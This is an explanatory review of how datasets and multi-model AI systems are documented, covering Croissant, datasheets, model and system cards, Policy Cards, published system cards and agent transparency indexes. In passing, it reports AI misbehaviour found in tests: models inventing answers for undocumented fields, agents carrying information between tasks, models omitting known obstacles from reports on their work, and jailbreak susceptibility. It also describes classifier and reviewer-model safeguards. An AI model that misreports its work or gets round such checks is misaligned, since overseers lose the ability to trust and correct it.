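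The format is particularly poor at recording consent. None of its 20 responsible-AI fields is for recording whether the people in the data agreed to its collection, or what they were told, though creators can put this in the general description of how they collected the data. MLCommons (2026) advertises "automated enforcement of consent and licensing" as a benefit of version 1.1, and creators can encode a rule such as "non-commercial use only". But a rule alone would omit the wording of the consent form, which a dataset consumer needs to judge a use that nobody had foreseen.

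Croissant has spread quickly, partly because software can produce much of it. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant records on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The site generates these records from the data files, so they cover structure and leave out consent, bias and suitable uses. The tool described in *Croissant Baker* (2026) likewise includes the responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, now requires a minimal set of these fields with every dataset submission. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warn that any submission without them will be flagged during review.

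### Letting language models fill in the fields

The missing information is often in the research paper that introduced a dataset. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could extract it. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in 30 fields for each of 602 papers: ten basic ones, such as the name and licence, and the 20 responsible-AI fields. Then 22 volunteers checked the entries for 102 of the papers against the text, giving each entry at least three ratings. The team used the corrected entries as reference answers and tested 24 extraction systems on 88 of these papers.

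Fixed rules scored the basic fields, and another language model graded the rest as correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). A system got zero on a field if it left out something the paper reported or filled in something the paper did not report. The average excluded fields that were correctly left empty.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1, and the weakest scored 0.391. These scores may be slightly too high. Two of the researchers graded 200 of the harder answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The grading model's grades matched theirs 71.5% of the time and were usually higher when they differed. Newer models may do better than those tested.

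In 2024, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues reported a higher accuracy of 81% for GPT-3.5. However, they tested it on only 12 papers, all from journals that specialise in describing datasets, and used different fields and scoring, so the two results are not comparable.

Incomplete answers made up 43% of the faults that volunteers found in the first model's entries, more than any other error. Information in the wrong field made up 19.5%, and invented information 9.7%. The best system scored 0.98 on intended uses, which almost every paper describes, but 0.66 on biases and 0.53 on sensitive personal information.

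Arda and colleagues also found that models tended to write an answer even when the paper gave none. This is serious in a field such as bias, because a reader would mistake a model's guess for a statement by the dataset's creators. Such gaps are common, since the volunteers found no documented answer for 36% of the responsible-AI entries.

Dividing the work into several steps made the results worse. In one design, five separate calls to the same model each handled a group of fields. For MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, the call that handled the annotators' backgrounds left the field empty, while other calls entered "graduate and undergraduate students" elsewhere in the record. The four multi-step designs cost more than a single pass and, with Sonnet 4.6, missed between 10.9% and 14.8% of the documented responsible-AI answers, compared with 2.4% for the single pass.

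In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set models the larger task of writing an entire data card or model card. They assembled 2,541 sets of sources, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same dataset or model. Language models wrote the reference cards from all three sources. Three small models produced drafts, and a larger one checked and combined them. The models under test were given only the paper.

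Because models wrote the references, much depends on how good the references were. Two doctoral students rated the references for a sample of 100 cards at about 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts. The paper's headline figure of 4.41 matches one student's average, and the two students agreed only moderately in their ratings.

Zhang and colleagues had three language models rate the quality of the generated cards, and measured completeness separately:

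$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{fields filled in both the generated card and the reference}}{\text{fields filled in the reference}}$$

MetaGAI's measure does not penalise a model for filling in a field that should be empty, whereas CroissantMiner's scoring does. A model that often does this could therefore look much better on MetaGAI's measure.

The highest-scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.30 out of 5 for quality on data cards and 4.55 on model cards, with completeness of 0.70 and 0.79. Its lead is hard to interpret because it also selected the evidence for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges.

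Every model wrote worse data cards than model cards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to papers that treat datasets as secondary and contain little about privacy or maintenance. Completeness was above 0.7 for well-documented fields such as a model's basic details but below 0.5 for ethics and maintenance. The three small models wrote very similar drafts on ethics, mostly because the sources had so little on the subject that each model produced much the same filler.

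Zhang and colleagues also describe a trade-off between faithfulness to the sources and completeness, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Qwen model came first on both, while GPT-5-Mini's model cards had the second-best quality score, 4.28, but filled in only 22% of the fields in the reference cards.

### Which aim each method serves

Gebru and colleagues object to automation because it removes the creators' opportunity to reflect. How strong this objection is depends on which of the datasheet's two aims a method is supposed to serve.

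| Method | What it does for creators' reflection | What it does for consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Raises the question of whose language they are collecting | Shows whether the speakers resemble the intended users |
| Nutrition label | Little, if software computes the figures | Allows quick comparison |
| Data card | Makes them decide what each reader needs | Gives an overview first and detail on request |
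| Speech datasheet | Raises 28 more decisions, ideally before recording starts | Explains the recordings and transcripts |
| Croissant record | Little for the automatic fields, more for those they write | Helps them find, load and check datasets |
| Model-written draft | Little, unless they rethink the draft | Makes published facts easier to find |

The objection hardly applies to older datasets, whose creators made the important decisions years ago, and consumers gain a lot from an automatically generated record. Hugging Face hosts more than 500,000 public datasets. Arda and colleagues estimate that the best system costs about 13 cents per paper, so it could process half a million for roughly $63,000. Not every dataset has a paper, but a team of people could not do the same work for close to that price.

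However, an extraction system can only recover facts that somebody wrote down. Of the 102 papers that volunteers checked, 43% described the annotators, 26% gave the collection dates and 13% explained how the creators had handled missing data. Better models could not extract details that the papers left out, because only the creators, if anyone, know them.

For new datasets, Arda and colleagues propose that a model write a draft and flag doubtful fields for the creators to review. Zhang and colleagues also regard generated cards as drafts that need human oversight. This would save time, but reviewers may accept too much of the draft. Arda and colleagues' original reference answers came from volunteers who corrected drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a check on ten papers, they had volunteers correct drafts by GPT-5.4 instead. Measured against the new reference answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from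 0.67 to 0.93, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Both sets of volunteers worked from the same papers, but each produced answers that favoured the model whose drafts they had corrected.

Ten papers is a small sample. Creators know their own data better than volunteers do, but they may also be in more of a hurry, with a submission deadline approaching. If a draft plausibly describes a dataset's biases, its creators could approve the text without considering what else might be wrong.

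It would be safer to limit model-written drafts to fields that creators can easily check, such as how they collected the data. The fields for bias, consent and unsuitable uses could start empty. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* already works somewhat like this. It finds the responsible-AI fields missing from an uploaded record and leaves the authors to fill them in, including the tasks they did not design the dataset for. Authors can still answer carelessly, but at least the answers come from people who know the data.

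## How to document a system made of several models

Even a complete record of the shop's training data would leave out which models its assistant uses and how they work together. The 2018 draft by Gebru and colleagues covered pretrained models and commercial APIs as well as datasets. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to another's, so developers can build on a model without having a copy of it. A datasheet for a pretrained model would have described its training data and its behaviour in tests.

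Gebru and colleagues began with datasets partly because developers usually judge models and APIs by their scores on fixed datasets, and those scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the datasets contain. They left models and APIs to later work. Within seven months, researchers at IBM proposed a document for whole AI services, and a team at Google proposed one for single models. Meta added a format for systems in 2022.

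### Model cards, FactSheets and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- to two-page document for a single trained model. Its nine sections cover basic details such as the version, intended uses, factors that may affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers should report results by group and by combinations of groups. One sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, shows that an unusually large share of the older men the model labels as smiling are not smiling, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

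The other sample card is for a classifier similar to the shop's safety classifier. It estimates how likely people are to see a comment as toxic, and its developers intended it to help human moderators, not replace them. An early version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did better, so Mitchell and colleagues want an updated card with every release.

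This card would be useful to the shop, but the shop could not use it to work out how many harmful replies the classifier lets through. The card mainly reports how well the classifier's scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones across all cut-offs, while the share of harmful text that the classifier misses depends on the cut-off the shop picks. The developers also tested the classifier on artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into templates, which are not much like an assistant's replies.

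A model card has no section for other models that supply the model's input or act on its output. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results, notes that model cards also have no dedicated structure for safety tests, which are central to evaluating general-purpose models.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting the service that a customer buys. One of its examples is a service that translates speech in one language into speech in another. The service might contain a speech recogniser, a translation model and a speech synthesiser, but the customer deals only with the recordings that go in and come out. A FactSheet is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually relying on its own tests. The proposed questions cover the service's purpose, performance, safety,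 security and history.

Arnold and colleagues argue that a system may be unsafe even if its components are safe, and vice versa. If another company made one of the models, that model's FactSheet would ideally go inside the FactSheet for the whole service. They expect service suppliers to press component makers for this information, as retailers press their own suppliers. This may work only for big customers, because a small business has much less leverage over a large AI company than a large retailer has over its suppliers.

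None of the questions proposed for FactSheets covers which models a service contains or how they are connected. Suppliers can also withhold details by answering "Proprietary". In a sample FactSheet for an imaginary fingerprint-checking service, this is the supplier's entire answer about how it monitors the service for declining performance. The supplier knows that the service works less well for people who have done manual labour, but it tested for unequal performance on its own staff and other office workers in the building.

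Documents about services have the opposite drawback to model cards. *EvalCards* points out that answers about customer workflows or monitoring depend on one deployment, so they may not apply to the model on its own.

*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, adds the missing diagram of how a system's components connect. Its system card opens with this diagram and a description of the system, and readers can click on a model to open its model card. A worked example follows one input through the system, and some cards could let readers change the input to see how the response changes. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) justifies going beyond model cards on the grounds that the company may use an image classifier to flag harmful posts in one system and to recommend posts in another.

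Readers of such a card can learn how a post moves through the system but not necessarily how well the system works. Procope and colleagues include a summary of overall performance but do not specify any tests. Meta tried the format on Instagram's feed and has since published 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram.

### Why accurate component documents are not enough

Suppose the shop's large language model has an accurate model card, which reports that the model produced harmful text in response to 2% of test requests. The safety classifier's card is also accurate, and reports that it misses 5% of harmful text. The obvious way to estimate how often harmful text reaches a customer is to multiply the two:

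$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

Out of 10,000 requests, the model would write 200 harmful replies and the classifier would let 10 of them through.

This assumes that the classifier misses the same share of this model's harmful text as it did of the harmful text in its tests. Its developers may have tested it on insults and threats, while the model's harmful replies are mostly friendly but dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. If the classifier misses half of those replies, 1% of requests end in harm. The figure is 2% if it misses all of them and zero if it catches all of them, so the two cards are consistent with anything from 0 to 2%.

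Neither developer has measured how often this classifier misses harmful text from this model, which is the number the shop needs. Even the 2% ceiling holds only if the model behaves in the shop as it did in its developer's tests. The shop's customers send different requests, and the search model adds passages that the developer never saw.

To find out, the shop has to test the assistant as a whole on requests like those its customers send. The test must be large, because if the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 100 requests would produce no harmful replies about nine times in ten. A test of 10,000 would produce about ten, which rules out a rate of 2% but leaves the true rate uncertain within a range of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. People or another model must also judge which replies are harmful, and they will make some mistakes.

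Classifiers also block harmless text. Suppose this one wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,800 harmless replies in the test, or 98 replies. If it also caught 190 of the 200 harmful ones, about a third of everything it blocked would be harmless. A shop that measured only harm might make the classifier stricter and never notice how many customers with ordinary questions about kitchen knives got no answer.

Routing causes a similar problem. Suppose the small language model correctly answered 80% of its developer's test questions, which included both easy and hard ones. The shop's router is supposed to send it only easy questions, so it may do much better than 80% there, unless the router often mistakes hard questions for easy ones. The shop can't tell from the model's card and the router's documents how accurate the model will be, because that depends on which questions the router misjudges.

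### What a system document has to add

A document for the whole system needs at least six things that the component documents cannot supply:

- A diagram of the components, with the version of each. Arnold and colleagues want it to be possible to establish exactly which version of a service was running at any time in the past. Meta mentions a complication, which is that it constantly tries out new features on its users, so one card may not fit everyone equally well.
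- The routing rules, including what happens when a model is unavailable. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell which model card applies to a given request.
- Tests of the whole system, with their dates and the kind of requests used.
- Results with the safeguards on and off. If the developers report only the results with safeguards on, readers cannot tell whether the model rarely writes harmful text or the classifier catches a lot of it. They need to know this to judge how much damage a faulty classifier could do.
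- The person or company that answers for each component. A customer who complains about a wrong refund should not have to work out whose model caused it.
- The events that trigger an update. Arnold and colleagues want a new version of the FactSheet after any change to the service. This is sensible for a new model, but a shop that edits its help pages every day cannot repeat a test of 10,000 requests each time, so the document should separate changes that need a full retest from those that need only a note.

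The supplier of the shop's assistant might fill in these fields as follows, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Components and versions | Safety classifier 3.1 checks the message; search model 2.0 finds passages; router 5.2 picks small model 4.0 or large model 2.0; safety classifier 3.1 checks the reply |
| Routing rules | Questions with a difficulty score below 0.6 go to the small model and the rest to the large one. If the large model is down, a person answers |
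| Whole-system test | 10,000 customer questions from October 2026, run in November. 9,300 correct answers |
| Safeguards off and on | 200 harmful replies with the classifier off, 40 with it on. It also blocked 98 harmless replies |
| Responsibility | The supplier answers for the router, search model, small model and classifier; an AI company for the large model; the shop for its policy pages |
| Update triggers | Full retest after a new model, classifier or routing score. Short test after a change to the returns policy. Review after any serious complaint |

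In this example, the classifier missed 40 of 200 harmful replies, or 20%, which is four times the miss rate on its own card. As a result, customers receive harmful replies to 0.4% of requests instead of the expected 0.1%. The shop could not have learned this from any of the component documents.

The document would also help if the assistant started quoting a returns deadline that the shop had abandoned. The developers could use the diagram to find the parts that might be at fault, then replay the question with each language model. If both models receive the correct policy page but only the small one gives the old deadline, the cause is probably its training. If both repeat an outdated page, the search model's collection needs correcting. The developers would still need a log of the original conversation, because the document describes only how the system normally handles requests.

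Procope and colleagues warn that attackers could use a detailed card to reverse-engineer the system, and suggest giving different readers different levels of detail. The shop could publish its test results and a simple diagram but keep the classifier's exact cut-off private. This protects the system fairly easily, although outsiders then have to take more of the document on trust.

### Hazard numbers and rules for agents

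Two proposals from 2025 include much more specific fields. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) object that most system cards concentrate on the main model and leave out the software around it. They argue that the risk of an assistant that searches documents often depends less on the language model than on who can read its document database, which sources it can reach and what it stores temporarily. They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible. If the shop's search model could reach other customers' orders, a language model that worked as intended might still quote them.

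The Hazard-Aware System Card has three required parts. The blueprint contains a diagram of the components and data flows, the version of each main model, links to bills of materials, and the system's intended scope. The hazard analysis lists the harms that the developers found before release, the likelihood of each, and the safeguard they built against it. The last part lists the security flaws and safety hazards that the developers have fixed in the current version. The card makes details of how agents are arranged optional, which is odd because a team of agents is hard to understand without them.

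Each hazard gets an identifier, such as ASH-2025-0142, where ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard, 2025 is the year of discovery and 0142 is a running count. The scheme is based on CVE numbers, which software companies use to refer to known security flaws. With a shared number, the shop could ask its supplier whether a hazard found in another company's assistant also affected the shop's own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that, without a central body to issue the numbers, each company assign its own, but they admit that numbers could overlap. Two companies might then use ASH-2025-0142 for unrelated hazards, and the shop's question would have no clear answer.

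The example is an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by mentioning celebrity wellness trends. The developers give the hazard a number, make the safety classifier more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and add an instruction to the main model. They then publish version 1.3 of the card, which lists the parts they changed. A reader can see that two components changed in response to one fault, which neither component's own document would show. The format has room for test results, but the entry has no figures for how often the trick worked before and after the fix. Including them would make the example much more convincing.

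Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to produce most of the card whenever developers build a new version of the system. Other software could then block a release if the card had no security contact or listed a hazard without stating what the developers had done about it. This check would catch forgotten fields, but a developer could pass it by listing a safeguard that doesn't work.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a document that sets out what an agent may do in one deployment, in a form that software can read. The card's ten sections include the agent's scope, its rules, actions it must always take, what to log, performance targets and who approves changes. Each rule allows an action, denies it or passes it to a person.

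One sample card is for a banking agent that makes payments in Britain. It can make a payment of up to £2,000 by itself if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the customer has paid this recipient before, and a few other conditions hold. It must ask a person about a first payment of £1,000 or more to a new recipient. It must refuse any payment if the identity check failed. Under a second card, an assistant that sorts patients by urgency may never issue a diagnosis or prescription.

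Exact rules are easier to check than a sentence such as "use with appropriate oversight", and checking them exposes problems. A low-risk payment of £500 to a new recipient matches none of the three banking rules printed in the paper, because the "allow" rule requires a familiar recipient and the "ask a person" rule starts at £1,000. A payment of £500 to a familiar recipient can match both rules if the customer's location looks wrong. The full card may deal with these cases, but the validation checks that Mavračić lists cover problems such as missing fields, impossible dates and unknown results, not gaps or conflicts between rules.

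The rules also depend on other components. The banking agent's limits are only as reliable as the risk score, which in a real bank would often come from another model. If that model gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.3, the agent can follow its Policy Card perfectly and still send the money. A system document would need to report the score's accuracy, but a Policy Card has no field for it.

How well the card works also depends heavily on what enforces it. Mavračić describes both software that checks each action from outside and agents that read the card and check their own actions. The outside check is much safer for payments and refunds, because it can stop a forbidden payment whatever the agent tries to do, while an agent checking itself might misread or ignore the rule.

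The four formats cover the six fields unevenly.

| Field | FactSheet | Meta's system card | Hazard-Aware System Card | Policy Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components and versions | Service version, no diagram | Diagram with linked model cards | Diagram with model versions | Links to other documents |
| Routing rules | No | Partly, through the diagram and example | Data flows only | No, only rules for actions |
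| Whole-system tests | Yes | Summary, tests not specified | Room for results | Targets for live performance |
| Safeguards on and off | Only for steps taken to reduce bias | No | Describes safeguards without a comparison | No |
| Responsibility | Supplier, plus component makers' FactSheets | Names the card's authors | Contacts | Owner and approvers |
| Update trigger | Any change to the service | Not specified | Each new build | Any change to the rules |

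None of the four formats requires a general comparison of results with safeguards on and off, although the classifier example shows how much this comparison can matter. FactSheets come closest, because suppliers who have tried to reduce bias should report their bias estimates from before and after the attempt. The same comparison could easily cover every safeguard.

There is little evidence on how the newer formats work in practice. Sidhpurwala and colleagues provide the imaginary chatbot and some demonstration code. Mavračić's sample cards pass an automatic check of their structure, but Mavračić reports no agent working under one in a real bank or clinic. So we don't know whether either format reduces harm, or even whether developers would keep it up to date.

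Frameworks for documenting whole systems have usually had little testing. Winecoff and Bogen's review lists eight, of which seven were evaluated only by filling in the document for a real or hypothetical case, and the eighth was not evaluated. A group that included several of the original FactSheets researchers later reported how machine-learning teams had used the format, so it has been tested beyond what its original paper describes.

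### Long documents and impatient readers

A document with all of these fields could easily run to dozens of pages, and people may not read it. Winecoff and Bogen warn that too much information leads readers to focus on some details and neglect others, especially when short of time. They quote a study participant who said that if finding something took a lot of effort, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds."

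One answer is to write less. A shorter document is easier to read and maintain, but the writer has to guess which details readers will need. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of a dataset of patients' records. How the hospital recorded dates matters to someone predicting patients' health over time, but not to someone sorting patients into broad groups. A short document for the shop's assistant might likewise leave out what happens when the large model is down, which readers would need to know during an outage.

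Another option is to write separate documents for different readers. The shop's manager could get one page and the supplier's engineers the full record. Each would have less to read, but somebody would have to update both documents, and if the two differed, readers might not know which was right.

Interactive documents avoid some of this duplication. With Procope and colleagues' clickable diagram, a manager can stop at the overview while an engineer opens the classifier's model card. These documents take more work to build, and a badly organised one can overwhelm readers as much as a long report.

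Software can also check some of the documentation and block a release if a hazard has no recorded safeguard. It will check every entry, while a person may stop reading after 40 seconds. But it can only apply rules that people wrote in advance, so the shop's manager would still have to decide whether harmful replies to 0.4% of requests are acceptable.

The participant complained about the effort of finding something, not about length itself, so a long document may be acceptable if the important parts come first. For the shop, the important parts are the results of the whole-system test and the uses the supplier advises against. They would fit on the first page, with the diagram below them and a link from each component to its own document.

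## What developers of deployed systems and agents disclose

Large AI companies already publish some of what such a system document would contain, in documents with various names. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compared the industry's formats and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards. Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft describes its Copilot products in "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose as system cards. The companies don't share a required list of contents, so a buyer can't assume that two documents with the same title cover the same things.

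### OpenAI, from a router to agents

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 is an early document about a product with a router. The card describes a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, for harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit.

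A reader could therefore tell which components the system had and what happened when the main models were unavailable. The routing rule was much vaguer than the numerical cut-off in the shop's document. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the rule could change after publication. Most of the test results were for single models. Readers could look up how often each model made factual errors, but not how often the router sent a hard question to the fast model.

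Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared documents from five leading developers and judged GPT-5's safety sections the most extensive. Those sections described attempts by several outside organisations to make the models misbehave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports dozens of tests but very little about data. It describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) at least named three groups of sources: public information from the internet, information from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated. That list would still answer only a small part of a datasheet's questions on collection. Neither card states which languages the data covers or whether anyone had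 consented to its use.

OpenAI credits some of GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes in the composition of its training data, but the card's data section doesn't explain what changed.

OpenAI is much clearer about which configuration it tested. It ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model alone, without the safeguards used in a product. It did the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the age protections switched on. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested the model with an extra safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Buyers need this kind of comparison with and without a safeguard, but the jailbreak results don't include one. OpenAI states that classifiers make successful attacks much harder in production, but the results don't show how much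 harder.

OpenAI does test one safeguard separately. In its coding product, Codex, and in its agents, a second model reviews certain commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI edited records of its employees' sessions to create 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, such as spending money without approval. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how many the reviewer would block. The test therefore covers both missed harm and needless blocking. However, with only 30 cases per category, a single case moves a category's score by more than three percentage points. OpenAI's employees may also use agents quite differently from a shop's staff.

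On 29 September, 26 days after it first published the card, OpenAI added an appendix about agents called dots. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and often passes work to subagents. In one test, a dot completed an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task. Its permissions often changed along the way without anyone telling it directly. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, appeared in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. OpenAI observed no severe violations. Testing one task at a time would not have produced either figure, and the second is more relevant to a shop whose agent handles refunds all day.

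The appendix has less on teams of agents. OpenAI tested whether dots would follow improper instructions that other agents had left on a message board, and the dots ignored the board in every run. None of the appendix's alignment tests isolates what happens when a dot delegates to its own subagents. This gap matters because an instruction such as "never refund more than £50 without asking" could get lost when one agent briefs another.

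In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a joint card for two newer models, Astra and Sol, with separate sections on data, internal use and safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, which helps a person choose between them but is not a rule for routing requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long commentary on the card, picks out several unflattering results. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Both had also become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Since OpenAI is evidently willing to publish bad test results, its reluctance to describe training data is harder to explain as a wish to look good.

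OpenAI also updates its documents often. The change log for GPT-6 Astra lists new appendices and corrections to health scores from a misconfigured test. But the record for one model can be spread across several documents. GPT-6 Luna first appeared in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, and OpenAI has since added an October update for Luna and an addendum dated 29 October to the list of documents on its *Deployment safety* page. The list also includes a separate model card for a safety classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

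### One Claude model with two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections against some high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A company that read only the product names might assume that Anthropic had trained two models.

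A third model can also be involved. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later. According to its change log, requests that triggered a safeguard against misuse for developing advanced language models now fell back to an Opus model, from another line of Claude models. Questions about biology can also fall back this way, and Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of them go to Claude Opus 4.8. If the shop's assistant ran on Fable 5, a customer who asked whether the mould in her blender was dangerous might get her answer from Opus 4.8, and the shop would then need that model's card too.

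It also matters which of the two configurations Anthropic tested. On its launch page, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for requests that the shared model answers, but it does not cover requests that go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests did, however, find similar levels of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Safeguards can also affect such results. The first version of the Fable 5 card had a footnote on the alignment of models under the earlier safeguards, and Anthropic removed the footnote when it changed the safeguards.

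A long card does not necessarily contain useful information about training data. Mowshowitz puts the Fable 5 card at 319 pages, but *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data, architecture and number of parameters as undisclosed. "Undisclosed" may mean that the data was described too generally to be useful, but such a description would be little better than none for someone checking whether the model learned from a particular dataset.

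### Google's linked model cards

Google's cards are shorter and better at showing which model another was built from. Under "model dependencies", Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists Gemini 3 Pro as the base. Readers must go to the older card for the architecture, the training data and how Google processed the data. Google meant that card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), to be fuller than its earlier ones, and hoped that more information on the training dataset would help other developers build on the model. Mamirov and colleagues describe the card's section on training data as detailed, though they were comparing it with other companies' model documents, not with datasheets.

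In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots reason about physical space. The card names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model and refers readers to that model's card for details of the data. In a summary of training data for the European Union, Google (2026) adds that Gemini 3.5 Flash is itself based on Gemini 3 Pro. A robot maker can trace the model back through these two earlier models, which Intercom's customers could not do for Fin. But Google describes what it added for the robotics model only as "additional datasets representing various embodied reasoning tasks", so the robot maker can't tell whether the new data shows factories, kitchens or computer simulations.

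Links save Google from maintaining several copies of the same text. They work less well for limitations, because a new model can have new faults. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations and acceptable uses. It does warn that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some areas but stops at January 2025 in others. Google doesn't name the areas, so the shop knows only that it should check any answer about a recent change in consumer law.

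The table compares what the three companies disclose about components and data.

| Product | Models identified | Links between models | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 series (2025) | Fast and reasoning models, with smaller versions | Router described in general terms | Three broad groups of sources |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Astra, with Sol and Luna in an appendix | A reviewer model checks some commands; dots use subagents | "Diverse datasets", with some filtering |
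| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | One model in two configurations | Some requests to Fable go to an Opus model | Undisclosed, according to DeepLearning.AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One model | Names its base model | Refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card |

### Thirty agents and their missing safety information

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document their own models, but many businesses buy agents from companies that built them on another developer's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025.

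They started with 95 candidates that language models had found through research queries, and checked the list against other catalogues. To be included, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act through tools and adapt to new tasks. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, such as by having at least 10,000 online searches or a company value of $1 billion. The agent had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. The shop's assistant would not qualify, because it handles only customer service. The final list has 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 that automate business tasks.

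For each agent, Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields in six categories:

- the product itself, including its price and release date
- the company and who is accountable
- technical capabilities, including the underlying models
- autonomy and human control
- interaction with websites and other systems
- safety and evaluation.

Of the 1,350 fields, 227 (17%) were empty because no public information could be found. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) had no public information. If the larger total includes these, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields (about 8%) were empty. Developers were thus far more likely to publish a price or a list of tools than safety test results. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

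Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, though some are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products. Many of the missing safety results therefore concern products whose base model has a long published card. Staufer and colleagues deliberately recorded features of the agent, not of its underlying model, so a developer could not fill a gap by pointing to OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's own experience supports this choice, though it may seem harsh on small companies. OpenAI found reason to run extra tests when it put GPT-6 Astra into dots.

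Staufer and colleagues counted published facts for the index and did not test the agents. The filled fields average 14 words, so they may contain much less than a datasheet's answers would. A second person reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. About a quarter replied, but only four made substantive comments. Some developers might have had public evidence that the researchers missed, though most did not use the chance to point it out.

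### What transparency scores measure

Two other projects give developers an overall score. For the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues used software to search the web for documentation of 50 models. Three language models then labelled the evidence on each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label was used. The whole process cost less than $3.

The score is out of 100. Safety tests count for 25 points and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, for 20. The training dataset is worth 7 points, its processing 6, and the date at which the model's knowledge ends 2, so a company could disclose nothing about its data and still score 85. Naming the other models that a model depends on is worth only 1 point. This weighting is probably wrong for buyers of multi-model systems, who can't look up any other information about the base model without its name.

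xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest losses were on tests for deception. That topic was worth 4 points for each of 50 models, or 200 in all, and the models lost 148 of them. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

These figures depend on how well the software searches and reads. If the search misses a document, the models will mark its contents as absent. Mamirov and colleagues describe their framework as having 23 subsections, although the table of weights lists 36. To validate the system, they ran it on many kinds of models. This is good evidence that it handles different formats, but weak evidence that a careful human reader would choose the same labels.

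Such comparisons are hard for people too, because model cards use different section names for the same information. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and the licence appeared under eight. The researchers recommend that developers also publish their documentation in a common machine-readable format, like Croissant for datasets.

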